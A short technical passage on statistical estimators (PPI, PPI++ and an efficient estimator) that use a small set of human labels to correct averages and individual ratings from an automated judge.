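PPI adds one number to the average and leaves every verdict unchanged, so it doesn't identify which approvals were mistaken. PPI++ gives a valid interval even if the judge's verdicts are random, in which case it ignores them.

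The efficient estimator produces a prediction for each item, so one set of labels can be used to correct both single ratings and their average. The average remains valid even when the predictions are poor, because the estimator corrects it using the errors measured on the labelled items. An analyst who wants to rely on single predictions still has to test them on held-out labels.
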